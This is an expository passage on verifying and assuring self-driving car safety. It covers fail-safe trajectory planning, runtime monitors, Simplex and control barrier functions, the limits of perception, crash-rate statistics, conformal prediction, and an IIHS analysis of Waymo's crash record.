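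Pek and colleagues later reported much shorter times in two simulated scenes. In the motorway scene, the fail-safe trajectory took the car onto the hard shoulder in case another vehicle suddenly moved into its lane. In the city scene, a pedestrian crossed on a red light 20 metres ahead of the car, which was doing 50 km/h and avoided her by following its fail-safe trajectory.

| Scene | Predicting others (ms) | Planning the fail-safe trajectory (ms) | Verifying it (ms) | Total (ms) |
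|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 11 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| City | 5 | 8 | 1 | 14 |

These times aren't directly comparable with the 4.2 seconds in Pittsburgh, because Pek and colleagues looked only 4 to 5 seconds ahead. They also calculated beforehand how far the car might stray from its plan, which had been the slow part of the earlier calculation.

In 2020, Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published another study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They recorded traffic during test drives in Munich and replayed it to the software, which looked three to six seconds ahead, according to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020). Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?* reports that the software never suggested an unsafe route. But recorded road users can't react to the automated car, so the replays can't show whether a driver would hit it from behind after it braked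 unexpectedly, or overtake it out of impatience.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, ran a related check on physical racing cars one-tenth of full size. Their program repeatedly calculates the positions the car could reach if it follows the main controller's command, and switches to a safety controller if any of them touch an obstacle, the edge of the track or the opponent's predicted positions. They tested it with several kinds of controller, including machine-learning ones, and in two-car races.

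They predict the opponent's motion by assuming that it keeps its speed and direction for a short time. An opponent that brakes or swerves can therefore leave the predicted set. The Munich group's prediction would still include that opponent, as long as it stayed within the legal and physical limits. The tests show that this kind of calculation can run on a small onboard computer, but they do not test a guarantee against everything another driver might legally do.

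### The price of caution

In the one-lane example, the stretch of road that the van might occupy grows from 6 metres to almost 39 in three seconds. Pek and colleagues acknowledge that over long periods the predicted sets can block the whole drivable area. They therefore keep the verified part of the plan short, but it must last long enough for the car to reach a safe state.

A gentler fail-safe stop is more comfortable for passengers but can make the car reject far more plans, because the circle of positions another vehicle could reach has longer to grow. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to stop at 8 m/s², 5 seconds at 4 m/s² and 10 seconds at 2 m/s². Before any trimming, the circle would by then have a radius of 25, 100 or 400 metres respectively, so halving the braking quadruples the radius. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018)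 uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

Benjamin Heydecker, who studies transport at University College London, thought the 2020 system would drive slowly, stopping and starting, because it doesn't anticipate what people are likely to do. In one of the study's examples, the car steers around a pedestrian on the pavement in case she steps out. John McDermid of the University of York noted that in one figure the car would be on a fail-safe path more than half the time, which could annoy or even endanger other road users.

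In TUM's account, by contrast, Althoff says the simulations showed no loss of driving performance. The group's earlier framework paper explains how both claims could be partly true. A car that starts a fail-safe trajectory often doesn't finish it, since new measurements reduce the uncertainty and a new plan soon passes the check. Pek and colleagues also choose fail-safe trajectories with little jerk, so starting one needn't be uncomfortable. This answers the complaint about comfort better than the complaint about other drivers, whose reactions a replay can't include.

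### When someone breaks the law

The guarantee is weakest when another road user does something illegal. Althoff and Dolan allow for some violations in advance, for example by letting other vehicles exceed the speed limit by 20%. The software drops its other assumptions only when it detects that someone has violated them. In another of their scenarios, an oncoming vehicle leaves its lane 5.9 seconds into the manoeuvre. The software then predicts that vehicle's movements without assuming it will stay in its lane, and the autonomous car brakes to a standstill before the other vehicle could reach it.

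That worked because there was still enough room. The car's reserve stop was safe only under the old assumption, and dropping that assumption doesn't give the car a new safe stop. If two vehicles approach each other, each at 14 m/s, and one crosses the centre line when they are 20 metres apart, they meet in about 0.7 seconds. The car may then have no safe option, and the induction has already failed. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* warns that when others break the rules, the fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision.

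Several of the academics quoted by the Science Media Centre made this their main objection. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex argued that a system based on how people actually behave could prevent some crashes that this one would not, and that the bereaved would take little comfort from knowing who was at fault. He acknowledged the study's suggestion to relax the assumption for some pedestrians, but asked how the car would know when to do so. If it did so only near registered schools, he argued, it would miss groups of children elsewhere. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield similarly doubted that the car's sensors could detect that a pedestrian was looking at a phone, an example used in the study.

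Relaxing the assumption for everyone would enlarge the predicted sets and bring back the problem that the robot proof by Mitsch and colleagues has with oncoming traffic.

### Faster and less cautious prediction

Recent work tries to make these checks faster or less cautious, usually by giving up part of the guarantee. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, note that a planner often needs to know only how far another vehicle could move towards the car. Their method takes a range of possible models of that vehicle, picks one that allows nearly the most movement in that direction, and calculates the reachable set for that model alone.

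In a simulation of a small vehicle, this took 0.154 seconds, compared with 0.457 seconds for the full set. With three or more directions the speed advantage disappears, because the program has to start again for each one. In the directions that Das and Ornik tabulate, the result fell up to 4.8% short of the full set. The full set is an over-approximation, so the true shortfall may be smaller, but a set that might be too small can't be used in the induction without an extra margin.

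Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapt the prediction to each driver. Their software starts with an estimate of how sharply a driver is likely to accelerate, brake and steer, and widens this estimate whenever the driver exceeds it. The software predicts a smaller range of movements for a calm driver than for an aggressive one. The planner also optimises the intended trajectory and the backup together, which avoids a sudden switch between them. They report more efficient and comfortable driving in simulations and real-world experiments, while maintaining safety.

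The method is weakest when a driver first behaves unexpectedly. If a driver who has always braked gently brakes as hard as possible, the software enlarges the set only after the hard braking has begun. Yang and colleagues note that their method is compatible with worst-case analysis if the initial estimate includes the worst case. But their updates only enlarge the estimate, so a car that started from the worst case would never become less cautious. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) also bases its predictions on observed behaviour, but leaves testing them in a motion planner to future work.

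## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

The Munich safety layer has to compute where everyone nearby could be several seconds from now. Many runtime monitors only check a rule against the car's readings as they arrive and raise an alarm when the rule fails.

A runtime monitor checks only the trace that is happening, whereas a design-stage proof covers every trace that the model allows. The monitor can treat the driving software as a black box, so it can check a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. However, it finds a fault only when the fault occurs on the road, with people in the car.

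### Verdicts on an unfinished drive

During a drive, the monitor has only the beginning of the trace. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines the verdict by considering every way in which the trace could continue:

- Satisfied: every continuation obeys the rule.
- Broken: every continuation breaks the rule.
- Undecided: some continuations obey it and others break it.

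A verdict of "satisfied" or "broken" is final, because nothing that happens later can change it.

The rule G(gap > 0) has no time limit, so a monitor can report a violation but never final success. A collision makes the verdict "broken". If the car has not collided, the verdict stays "undecided" however long it has driven, because it could still crash later. If the rule had a one-hour limit, the monitor could report success after an hour without a collision.

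For some rules, a runtime monitor can never reach a final verdict of satisfied or violated. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. Any finite record of its flights could continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that violates it.

A verdict of "undecided" gives little information about a car that has driven well all day. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a four-valued logic in which an unbroken safety property counts as "presumably true". This label is still provisional, and it would also apply to a car half a second from a crash.

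The verdict also depends on what the monitor can observe. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define the verdict by what an observer can infer from the observations so far, given a model of the system. If the model ruled out every future collision, the monitor could return "true" immediately, but the guarantee would then come from the model. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for monitors that observe only part of the trace. One of them means that no continuation of the trace will let the monitor determine whether the rule holds. This could be the right verdict for a rule about the gap behind a car whose rear sensor has failed.

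### Raising the alarm early enough

A monitor for "never collide" reports a violation at the moment of impact, which may help a crash investigator but is too late to prevent the crash. To prevent crashes, the monitor has to check a condition that fails earlier, while the car can still avoid the collision.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the alarm must come before the car reaches its stopping distance, because the car needs time to take a reading, run the check and apply the brakes. The stopping condition v² ≤ 2bx doesn't allow for this delay. Suppose the delay is 0.3 seconds and the main controller accelerates at 2 m/s² in the meantime. By the same calculation as for the stop-sign controller, a car that travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² then needs the alarm at 48.5 metres instead of 40.

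*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method for constructing such conditions. An engineer chooses a quantity that must stay at or above zero, such as the distance to an obstacle, and an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve. For any state of the car, the function h gives the lowest value that the quantity would reach if the car began the manoeuvre from that state. If h is at least zero, the manoeuvre will keep the quantity from falling below zero.

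For braking, the distance D to a stationary obstacle is lowest when the car has stopped, so

h = D − v²/2b

For braking, the monitor checks the stopping condition described earlier. For a swerve, there may be no simple formula, and the program then has to simulate the manoeuvre for a limited time ahead. The choice of manoeuvre also affects how often the monitor intervenes. A car that can no longer stop may still have room to swerve, so a monitor based only on braking will sometimes intervene earlier than necessary.

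### Evaluating signal temporal logic during the drive

A robustness score summarises a finished trace. For an unfinished one, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, calculate an interval that contains every score the trace could still end up with. It works as follows:

1. Each reading that has arrived gets its exact score. Each future reading gets the whole range of values it could take.
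2. For "always", the program takes the minimum of the lower ends and the minimum of the upper ends. For "eventually", it takes the maximum of each.
3. When a new reading arrives, its exact score replaces the range, and the program updates only the parts of the formula that this changes.

The rule is broken if the upper end is below zero and satisfied if the lower end is above zero. Take the five spare distances from the earlier example (6, 3, 1, −0.5 and 2 metres), and suppose that any reading must lie between −30 and 100 metres:

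| Readings so far | Latest reading (m) | Interval for the final score (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −30 to 6 | undecided |
| 2 | 3 | −30 to 3 | undecided |
| 3 | 1 | −30 to 1 | undecided |
| 4 | −0.5 | −30 to −0.5 | broken |
| 5 | 2 | −0.5 to −0.5 | broken |

The upper end falls as the car gets closer to breaking the rule, which gives some warning. The lower end stays at −30 until the last reading because the method ignores how fast the distance can change. Accounting for that would require predicting the car's motion, as reachability-based checks do.

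Some monitors wait for all the data that a formula refers to before giving a verdict. The monitoring tool *mstlo* (2026) offers both this delayed mode and an "eager" one. For example, a rule might require the car to stop within 5 seconds whenever a pedestrian steps into the road during the next 60 seconds. A delayed monitor needs 65 seconds of data to give a verdict. If a pedestrian steps out at the start and the car keeps going, an eager monitor can report the violation after 5 seconds.

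Deshmukh and colleagues tested their method mainly on simulations, where stopping a run as soon as the verdict was certain saved 10–20% of the simulation time in most experiments. Monitoring added less than 1%. They treat each signal as constant between samples, so their monitor can miss a brief violation between two samples.

### Simplex

An alarm is useful only if something acts on it. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, recommend the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

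- The main controller drives the car almost all the time. It can be as complicated as its designers like, and nobody has to verify it.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify. It might only be able to brake in its lane.
- The switch chooses which of the two controls the car.

In each cycle, the switch checks every state the car could reach before the next cycle if it carried out the main controller's command. If the backup could keep the car safe starting from any of those states, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the backup takes over while it can still keep the car safe. The safety argument is the same induction as for the Munich planner, and it depends only on the backup and the switch. Zenseact's safety controller and the model racing cars of Musau and colleagues both work this way.

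The backup controller has to keep the car safe starting from the state in which it takes over. Suppose the main controller is steering around a parked van and the car is halfway into the next lane when the backup takes over. A backup that engineers verified only for cars driving straight ahead might stop the car across both lanes, or hit the van while trying to return. The switch therefore has to check the car's heading and sideways speed as well as its distance from the van.

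If the switch returned control as soon as the condition held again, the main controller might accelerate and soon trigger another alarm. The car would then alternate between braking and accelerating. One remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it. For example, the switch could take control from the main controller at 48.5 metres and return it only at 60 metres.

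Fremont and colleagues also want monitors to detect when a car is about to leave its operational design domain, since design-stage guarantees apply only inside it. They describe a way to derive such a monitor automatically. A tool takes the car's design and models of its sensors, and extracts conditions on the sensor readings that guarantee the car is safe. They say the main difficulties are building good sensor models and keeping false alarms rare.

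### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the main controller's command entirely. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a function h of the state that is at least zero when the car is safe, and the car may use only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = 0.5h, for instance, h may fall by up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres, but may not fall at all when it reaches zero. The car can approach the edge of the safe set but has to slow its approach as it gets closer. Earlier versions of the method required h never to fall anywhere, which Ames and colleagues consider stronger than necessary.

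For car following, they use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, v is the car's speed and τ is the smallest allowed time gap. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed u and the car accelerates at a, then ḣ = u − v − τa. With α(h) = 0.5h, the inequality becomes

a ≤ (u − v + 0.5h)/τ

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s behind a van doing 18, with a time gap of 1.8 seconds:

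| Distance (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 38 | 2 | −0.6 |
| 36 | 0 | −1.1 |

A program called a safety filter finds the allowed command closest to the one the main controller requested. At 40 metres, it would change a request to accelerate at 1 m/s² into one to hold the speed, but leave a request to brake unchanged. The speed term in h is essential because the rate of change of D alone depends only on the two speeds, so the filter could not affect it immediately by changing the acceleration.

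The car can still leave the safe set because of noise or an inaccurate model. When h is negative, the inequality requires h to rise, so the filter brings the car back towards the safe set.

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) reports a test of a similar filter on a full-size heavy truck without a trailer, also with a time gap of 1.8 seconds. The ordinary cruise controller violated the distance condition and collided, while the filtered one behaved safely. The filter included an adjustable term to allow for differences between the simple model and the real truck.

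The inequality can require more braking than a car has. If the car in the example were 36 metres behind a stationary lorry, h would be zero and the filter would require braking at 11.1 m/s². With brakes that can deliver only 5 m/s², the car would need 40 metres to stop and would hit the lorry. Under Ames and colleagues' definition, h is a control barrier function only if the car always has an available command that satisfies the inequality, so D − τv doesn't qualify for this car and this lorry. The function built from the braking manoeuvre gives h = 36 − 40 = −4, which correctly classifies the state as unsafe.

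### Deriving a monitor from a proof

A theorem about a model applies to a real drive only if the car behaves as the model allows. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, turns a verified model into a formula that a car can check as it drives, together with a proof that the formula is correct. Fulton and Platzer explain ModelPlex in *Safe AI for CPS* using the example of a car approaching a fixed obstacle. The car can accelerate or brake, and a disturbance within known limits changes its actual acceleration.

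ModelPlex can produce two monitors for this car:

- The controller monitor compares the state just before and just after each decision. It accepts "accelerate" only if the car could accelerate until the next decision and still stop in time.
- The model monitor also compares the car's motion with the equations. It accepts the new position and speed only if the model could have produced them.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and, in the model, braking slows it at 5 m/s², with a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² either way. After 0.1 seconds, its speed should be between 19.45 and 19.55 m/s. If the measured speed is 19.7 m/s, the car slowed at only 3 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, and the model monitor raises an alarm.

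When the controller monitor rejects a command, the car can brake instead. An alarm from the model monitor is harder to handle, because the proof no longer applies to any command. Fulton and Platzer use both monitors to restrict software that learns by trial and error. While the model fits, the software may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. When the model stops fitting, the software may choose any action and gets a reward for returning to states that the model describes. In experiments, this approach brought the software back to those states quickly, but the safety guarantee no longer holds unless the deviation from the model has a known limit.

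On the wet road, the alarm would also come too late. The car can detect weak braking only after it starts to brake, perhaps 40 metres from an obstacle, when it needs 67 metres to stop. Another algorithm that Fulton and Platzer describe keeps several models and satisfies the controller monitor of every model that observations have not yet ruled out. A car with a dry-road and a wet-road model would keep the longer distance until it had evidence of good grip. It would have to drive somewhat slower, and the method helps only if one of the models is right.

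ModelPlex monitors can also raise false alarms. If the derivation simplifies the formula, the resulting monitor may reject some behaviour that the model allows.

### The Autoware study

In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Daisuke Ishii of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology applied this approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system that companies and researchers use on real vehicles. He studied the controller that makes the vehicle follow a planned path. It picks a point ahead on the path, steers along an arc towards it and adjusts the speed to match the plan. For a point 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, the arc has a radius of about 50 metres.

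Ishii's detailed model contains trigonometry that KeYmaera X handles poorly, so he proved his theorems about a simpler model. The simpler model allows any steering and acceleration that meet certain conditions. For example, the target point must lie close to the arc, and the car must have enough distance left to reach the target speed. He proved that the car stays near the arc and that its speed is within the set tolerance whenever it reaches the target. He also proved that from any such state, some sequence of commands takes the car to the target.

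He then checked whether Autoware met the conditions, using logs from 163 simulated driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. He ran the tasks in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which models the vehicle in more detail, and divided the logs into short windows that each ended at a target point. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

| What happened in the window | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
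|---|---|---|
| The starting state was outside the proof's assumptions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions held and the car reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions held but the car missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A condition failed but the car reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition failed and the car missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The zeros are the most encouraging result, and they held for every tolerance that Ishii tried. The theorem doesn't fully explain them, because it guarantees only that a suitable sequence of commands exists, and Autoware might have issued a different one. The zeros are therefore partly an experimental finding, based on about 2,700 windows in one simulator and 2,000 in the other.

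Tighter tolerances fitted Autoware much less well. At 0.05 metres, the share of windows in which all conditions held and the car reached the target fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. When the speed tolerance was loosened to 3.2 m/s, a condition still failed in 6% of windows in the simple simulator, but the car reached the target in three-quarters of those, so most of the alarms were false.

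At 15 m/s a car moves 45 centimetres between samples taken 0.03 seconds apart, so it can cross a target circle 40 centimetres wide without any sample landing inside it. Ishii's program therefore drew straight lines between consecutive samples and checked whether any line crossed the circle.

The model contains no other road users, so the study doesn't show that Autoware avoids collisions. The monitor ran after the drives had finished, so it couldn't have intervened. Ishii considers it fast enough to run during a drive, but leaves that and collision avoidance to future work. Some AWSIM tasks failed, and he has not yet established why.

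### False alarms and places where stopping is dangerous

Even a very accurate monitor can raise many false alarms because it runs so often, and each one could make the car brake suddenly in front of another driver. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly reports danger, a car would have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would have around 360 a day.

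Requiring three alarms in a row before braking would remove many false alarms, but it would also delay the response by 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres of travel at 20 m/s. It wouldn't help with errors that last, such as a shadow that looks like an obstacle for half a second.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that the main system has to plan around a backup that is easily triggered. The main system may correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe, yet have to choose a worse one because the first would set off emergency braking. They also suggest monitoring less important rules without intervening. A car that keeps coming within a metre of pedestrians may have a dirty sensor, but if the whole fleet does so, the design probably needs attention.

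A backup controller also needs a safe state to end in, and one isn't always available. Stopping is dangerous in a motorway lane and worse on a level crossing. Fremont and colleagues suggest a "minimal risk" manoeuvre or help from a human, in the car or at a remote station. But at 30 m/s, the car travels 150 metres in the five seconds that a person might need to understand the situation. Fremont and colleagues also propose backups that may break minor rules to obey critical ones, for example by parking where it is forbidden.

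A stopped car can cause harm without touching anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency responders, which a collision monitor would not have recorded as violations.

### The guard needs perception too

All the conditions above depend on distances and speeds that have to be measured. Bloomfield and Rushby regard measuring them as the central problem with guards, their term for components that check another system's behaviour and intervene. They call a system assuredly guarded if its guard works without machine learning and can be verified by conventional means. A drone that must stay inside permitted airspace can have such a guard, because an ordinary navigation system can detect whether the drone has left.

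A car's runtime monitor has to detect other vehicles, pedestrians and road markings, which usually requires learned perception. If the monitor uses the same list of objects as the planner and a pedestrian is missing from it, the monitor will approve a path that hits the pedestrian, even if its braking formula is correct. An attacker who deceives the cameras they share could also mislead both.

The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 shows that perception can fail even when the sensors detect a person. The car first detected the victim, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the tracking software never established a trajectory for her because of these changes. A guard that relied on that trajectory would have had no path to check.

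One remedy is a simple emergency backup that uses conventional software, much like the automatic braking in ordinary cars. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this is enough, because forward collisions are only one kind of hazard. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems somewhat reduced rear-end collisions but did not reduce side-on collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a reasonable counterargument, which is that a crash can begin in many ways but the last-second responses are few, essentially braking or swerving, so a set of simple guards might cover most cases. Someone would still have to show that the guards choose the right response every time.

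Another remedy is to give the guard its own sensors or perception software. The guard's perception task could be simpler than the planner's, because it could detect solid objects without identifying them and put a generous safety box around each. But when the two systems disagree, the car has to choose between them, and choosing the more cautious one brings back the false alarms.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements of these parts:

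| Arrangement | Main weakness | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard shares the planner's perception | Both miss the same objects | No |
| Guard has separate learned perception | Neither list of objects is assured | No |
| Several perception systems build one shared list | They may all fail in the same difficult scene | Weakly |
| Shared list from several systems, plus a conventional emergency backup | The backup is crude and may not cover every hazard | Yes, through the backup |

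They favour layered defences like the last arrangement, which resembles the protection of a nuclear power station. One system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a highly reliable third shuts it down if both fail. In a car, the middle layer would make emergency braking rarer. Suppose the planner identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer that also detected an obstruction could change lanes much earlier.

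They also suggest that the perception software could use its current picture of the scene to predict the next sensor readings, and treat a large error as a sign that the picture is wrong. If a car ahead suddenly disappears, for instance, the software could consider whether a white lorry, undetected against the clouds, is hiding it, and slow down or change lanes in the meantime.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists runtime safety assurance as an open problem for systems that learn the whole task from sensor readings to driving plan. A runtime monitor can check such a system's plan, but it needs reliable positions for other road users.

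Adding perception systems improves reliability, but how much is hard to establish. If two systems each miss an object once in 10,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. But if one in a hundred of the first system's failures happens in a scene that also makes the second miss the object, both miss it at least once in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that the failures are independent, and little reason to expect them to be, since some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

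## Measured crash rates and safety cases instead of proof

Engineers could prove a car's planner, monitor and backup controller correct and still not know how often the car will crash. The proofs assume that sensor errors and other drivers' behavior stay within stated limits, but they don't give the odds that either assumption fails. Many companies and regulators therefore start instead by counting crashes on the road and asking whether the rate is low enough.

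### Why settle for a rate

No car on a busy motorway can be guaranteed never to crash, so the RSS rule instead requires that the car never be to blame for a crash. Proof that a car follows this rule doesn't show how risky it is to ride in. A car could be proven never to cause a crash and still be hit by other drivers ten times every million miles. Most people would rather ride in a car that has no such proof but crashes only once every million miles, even if it is to blame for half of those crashes.

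People also accept some risk from every other kind of transport, and human drivers are licensed without a proof that they are safe. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) complained that Americans expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Even Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who invented RSS, also use a rate. They set a target of one death per billion hours of driving, which they took from air bags and aviation standards, and compare it to the chance that an aircraft's wing spontaneously comes off in flight.

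A crash record also includes crashes whose causes the models omit. If a car hits a cyclist because of a dirty lens, a software bug or a junction nobody thought to model, the crash still counts. Counting crashes requires no list of environment assumptions, but the counts are a guide to future driving only if it resembles the driving already counted.

### How many clean hours are enough

Suppose a car crashes at a steady rate of λ per hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance of no crash in n hours is e^(−λn). A tester who has seen n clean hours can look for the rate at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

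e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/n

The rule of three lets a tester who has recorded no crashes in n hours claim with 95% confidence that the true crash rate is at most 3/n per hour. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no crashes in that time would be less than 5%. To support a claim of at most one crash per million hours, the tester needs 3 million hours without a crash.

If the car does crash during the test, she needs more driving to support the same rate:

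| Crashes seen in n hours | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Hours needed to support one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 million |

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven ten hours a day, would drive 3 million hours in 300 days. To support a claimed rate of one crash per billion hours, the same fleet would have to drive for about 820 years without a crash.

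### The case against test miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued for RSS partly by attacking test miles. Their lemma takes an event that has probability p (less than 0.1) in each of 1/p independent trials, and shows that the chance of never seeing it is at least e^(−2), or about 14%. A clean record over 1/p hours therefore can't distinguish a car that fails at that rate from one that never crashes. (The actual chance is the 37% worked out earlier, but the lemma's lower figure is easier to prove.)

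Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They calculate that matching it at 30 miles per hour would take more than 30 million miles of testing, and that their own target of one per billion hours would take 30 billion. By the rule of three, showing either rate with 95% confidence would take three times as many miles, with no fatal accidents. They also argue that testing has to start again if engineers change a single line of the planning software, because nobody can tell whether the change introduced a new failure. A company could also accumulate its miles on empty roads, where driving is easy.

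They reject the usual shortcuts too:

- **Disengagements.** These are moments when a human safety driver has to take over. They happen more often than crashes, so they need fewer miles, but a car tested on quiet roads will have few of them. Near misses may also be a poor guide to crashes in rare, difficult cases.
- **Simulation.** Suppose a simulator predicts one driving policy's crash rate almost perfectly. Engineers then change the policy, and very occasionally the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not include that confusion, since the old policy never caused it.
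- **Scenario tests.** A car that passes a fixed list of situations may have been tuned to the list.

The lemma is correct, but it shows only that 1/p hours of testing are too few. With three times as many hours, the chance of a misleading clean record drops to 5%. Testing is hopeless because the target is one per billion hours, and that target rests on a guess about what society will accept. If people accepted the human rate, the 1,000-car fleet could supply the evidence in under a year.

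Rates of common crashes also take far less driving to measure than death rates. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so about 740,000 miles without such a crash would show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse. But a car that rarely has minor crashes might still kill people at the human rate, for instance if its few failures happen at high speed.

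The objection about software changes is harder to answer. A small patch probably doesn't make millions of earlier miles worthless as evidence, but there is no general formula for how much they still count. Software changes can also break a proof, but this problem is milder because once somebody has repaired the proof, a computer can recheck it in minutes, whereas a fleet needs months to build up a new record.

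### Conformal prediction

Statistics can also put a stated probability on a single forecast. The Munich safety layer keeps the car away from everywhere a pedestrian could legally get to. Conformal prediction instead produces a smaller region that contains her with a chosen probability, say 95%. It works like this:

1. Take a program that forecasts where pedestrians will be in one second, and 99 recorded scenes that it didn't learn from. The program can be a neural network that nobody understands.
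2. In each scene, measure the distance between the forecast and where the pedestrian actually went.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th. Suppose it is 0.8 metres.
4. On the road, draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around each new forecast, and plan to stay out of it.

The new scene's error brings the total to 100 errors. If the new scene is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. In general, with n scenes and an allowed miss probability of α, the radius is the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. To cover a three-second plan instead of one instant, engineers can use the largest error in each scene's three seconds.

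The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the forecasting program is, because a worse program gets a bigger circle. It does depend on exchangeability, which means that the scenes, including the new one, are equally likely to appear in any order. Scenes picked at random from the same traffic are exchangeable. But if engineers recorded their scenes in summer and the car is driving in snow, the new error is more likely to be among the largest, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds. The car can also cause this problem itself, because planning around the circles changes how it drives, and pedestrians may react differently to it.

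Even with exchangeable scenes, the 95% is an average across scenes. If children appear in 5% of them, a program could be wrong about every child and still reach 95% by being right about every adult.

A 95% guarantee is also far too weak for driving. A car that made ten such forecasts a second would on average get 1,800 wrong every hour, though most of those misses would be harmless. To reduce the chance of a miss to one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 recorded scenes, because with fewer the formula requires an error larger than any on record. The rule of three requires about as much data for failures this rare.

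### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo says its analysis of its first 56.7 million fully autonomous miles found 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Because Waymo has an interest in this result, independent analysis is stronger evidence.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Comparable crashes were difficult to find because companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside turning into a car park, whereas people report far less. About half of all human crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than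 people* (2026).

The researchers started with the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, without the automation engaged or without an actual crash, which left 736 crashes. They then judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Of the 736 crashes, 22% qualified, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

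The Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, the Waymo cars would have had about 203 crashes over that distance.

| Type of crash, per mile driven | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
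| – in Phoenix | 76% lower |
| – in Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| – in San Francisco | 35% lower |
| – in Austin | 4% higher (small sample) |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Crashes with no other vehicle | 85% lower |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

The overall difference is too large to be luck, because even allowing for random variation in a count of 64, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Critics of the Munich planner worried that cautious automated cars would brake when other drivers didn't expect it. Waymo's cars use different software, but the figure for being hit from behind suggests they don't have this problem.

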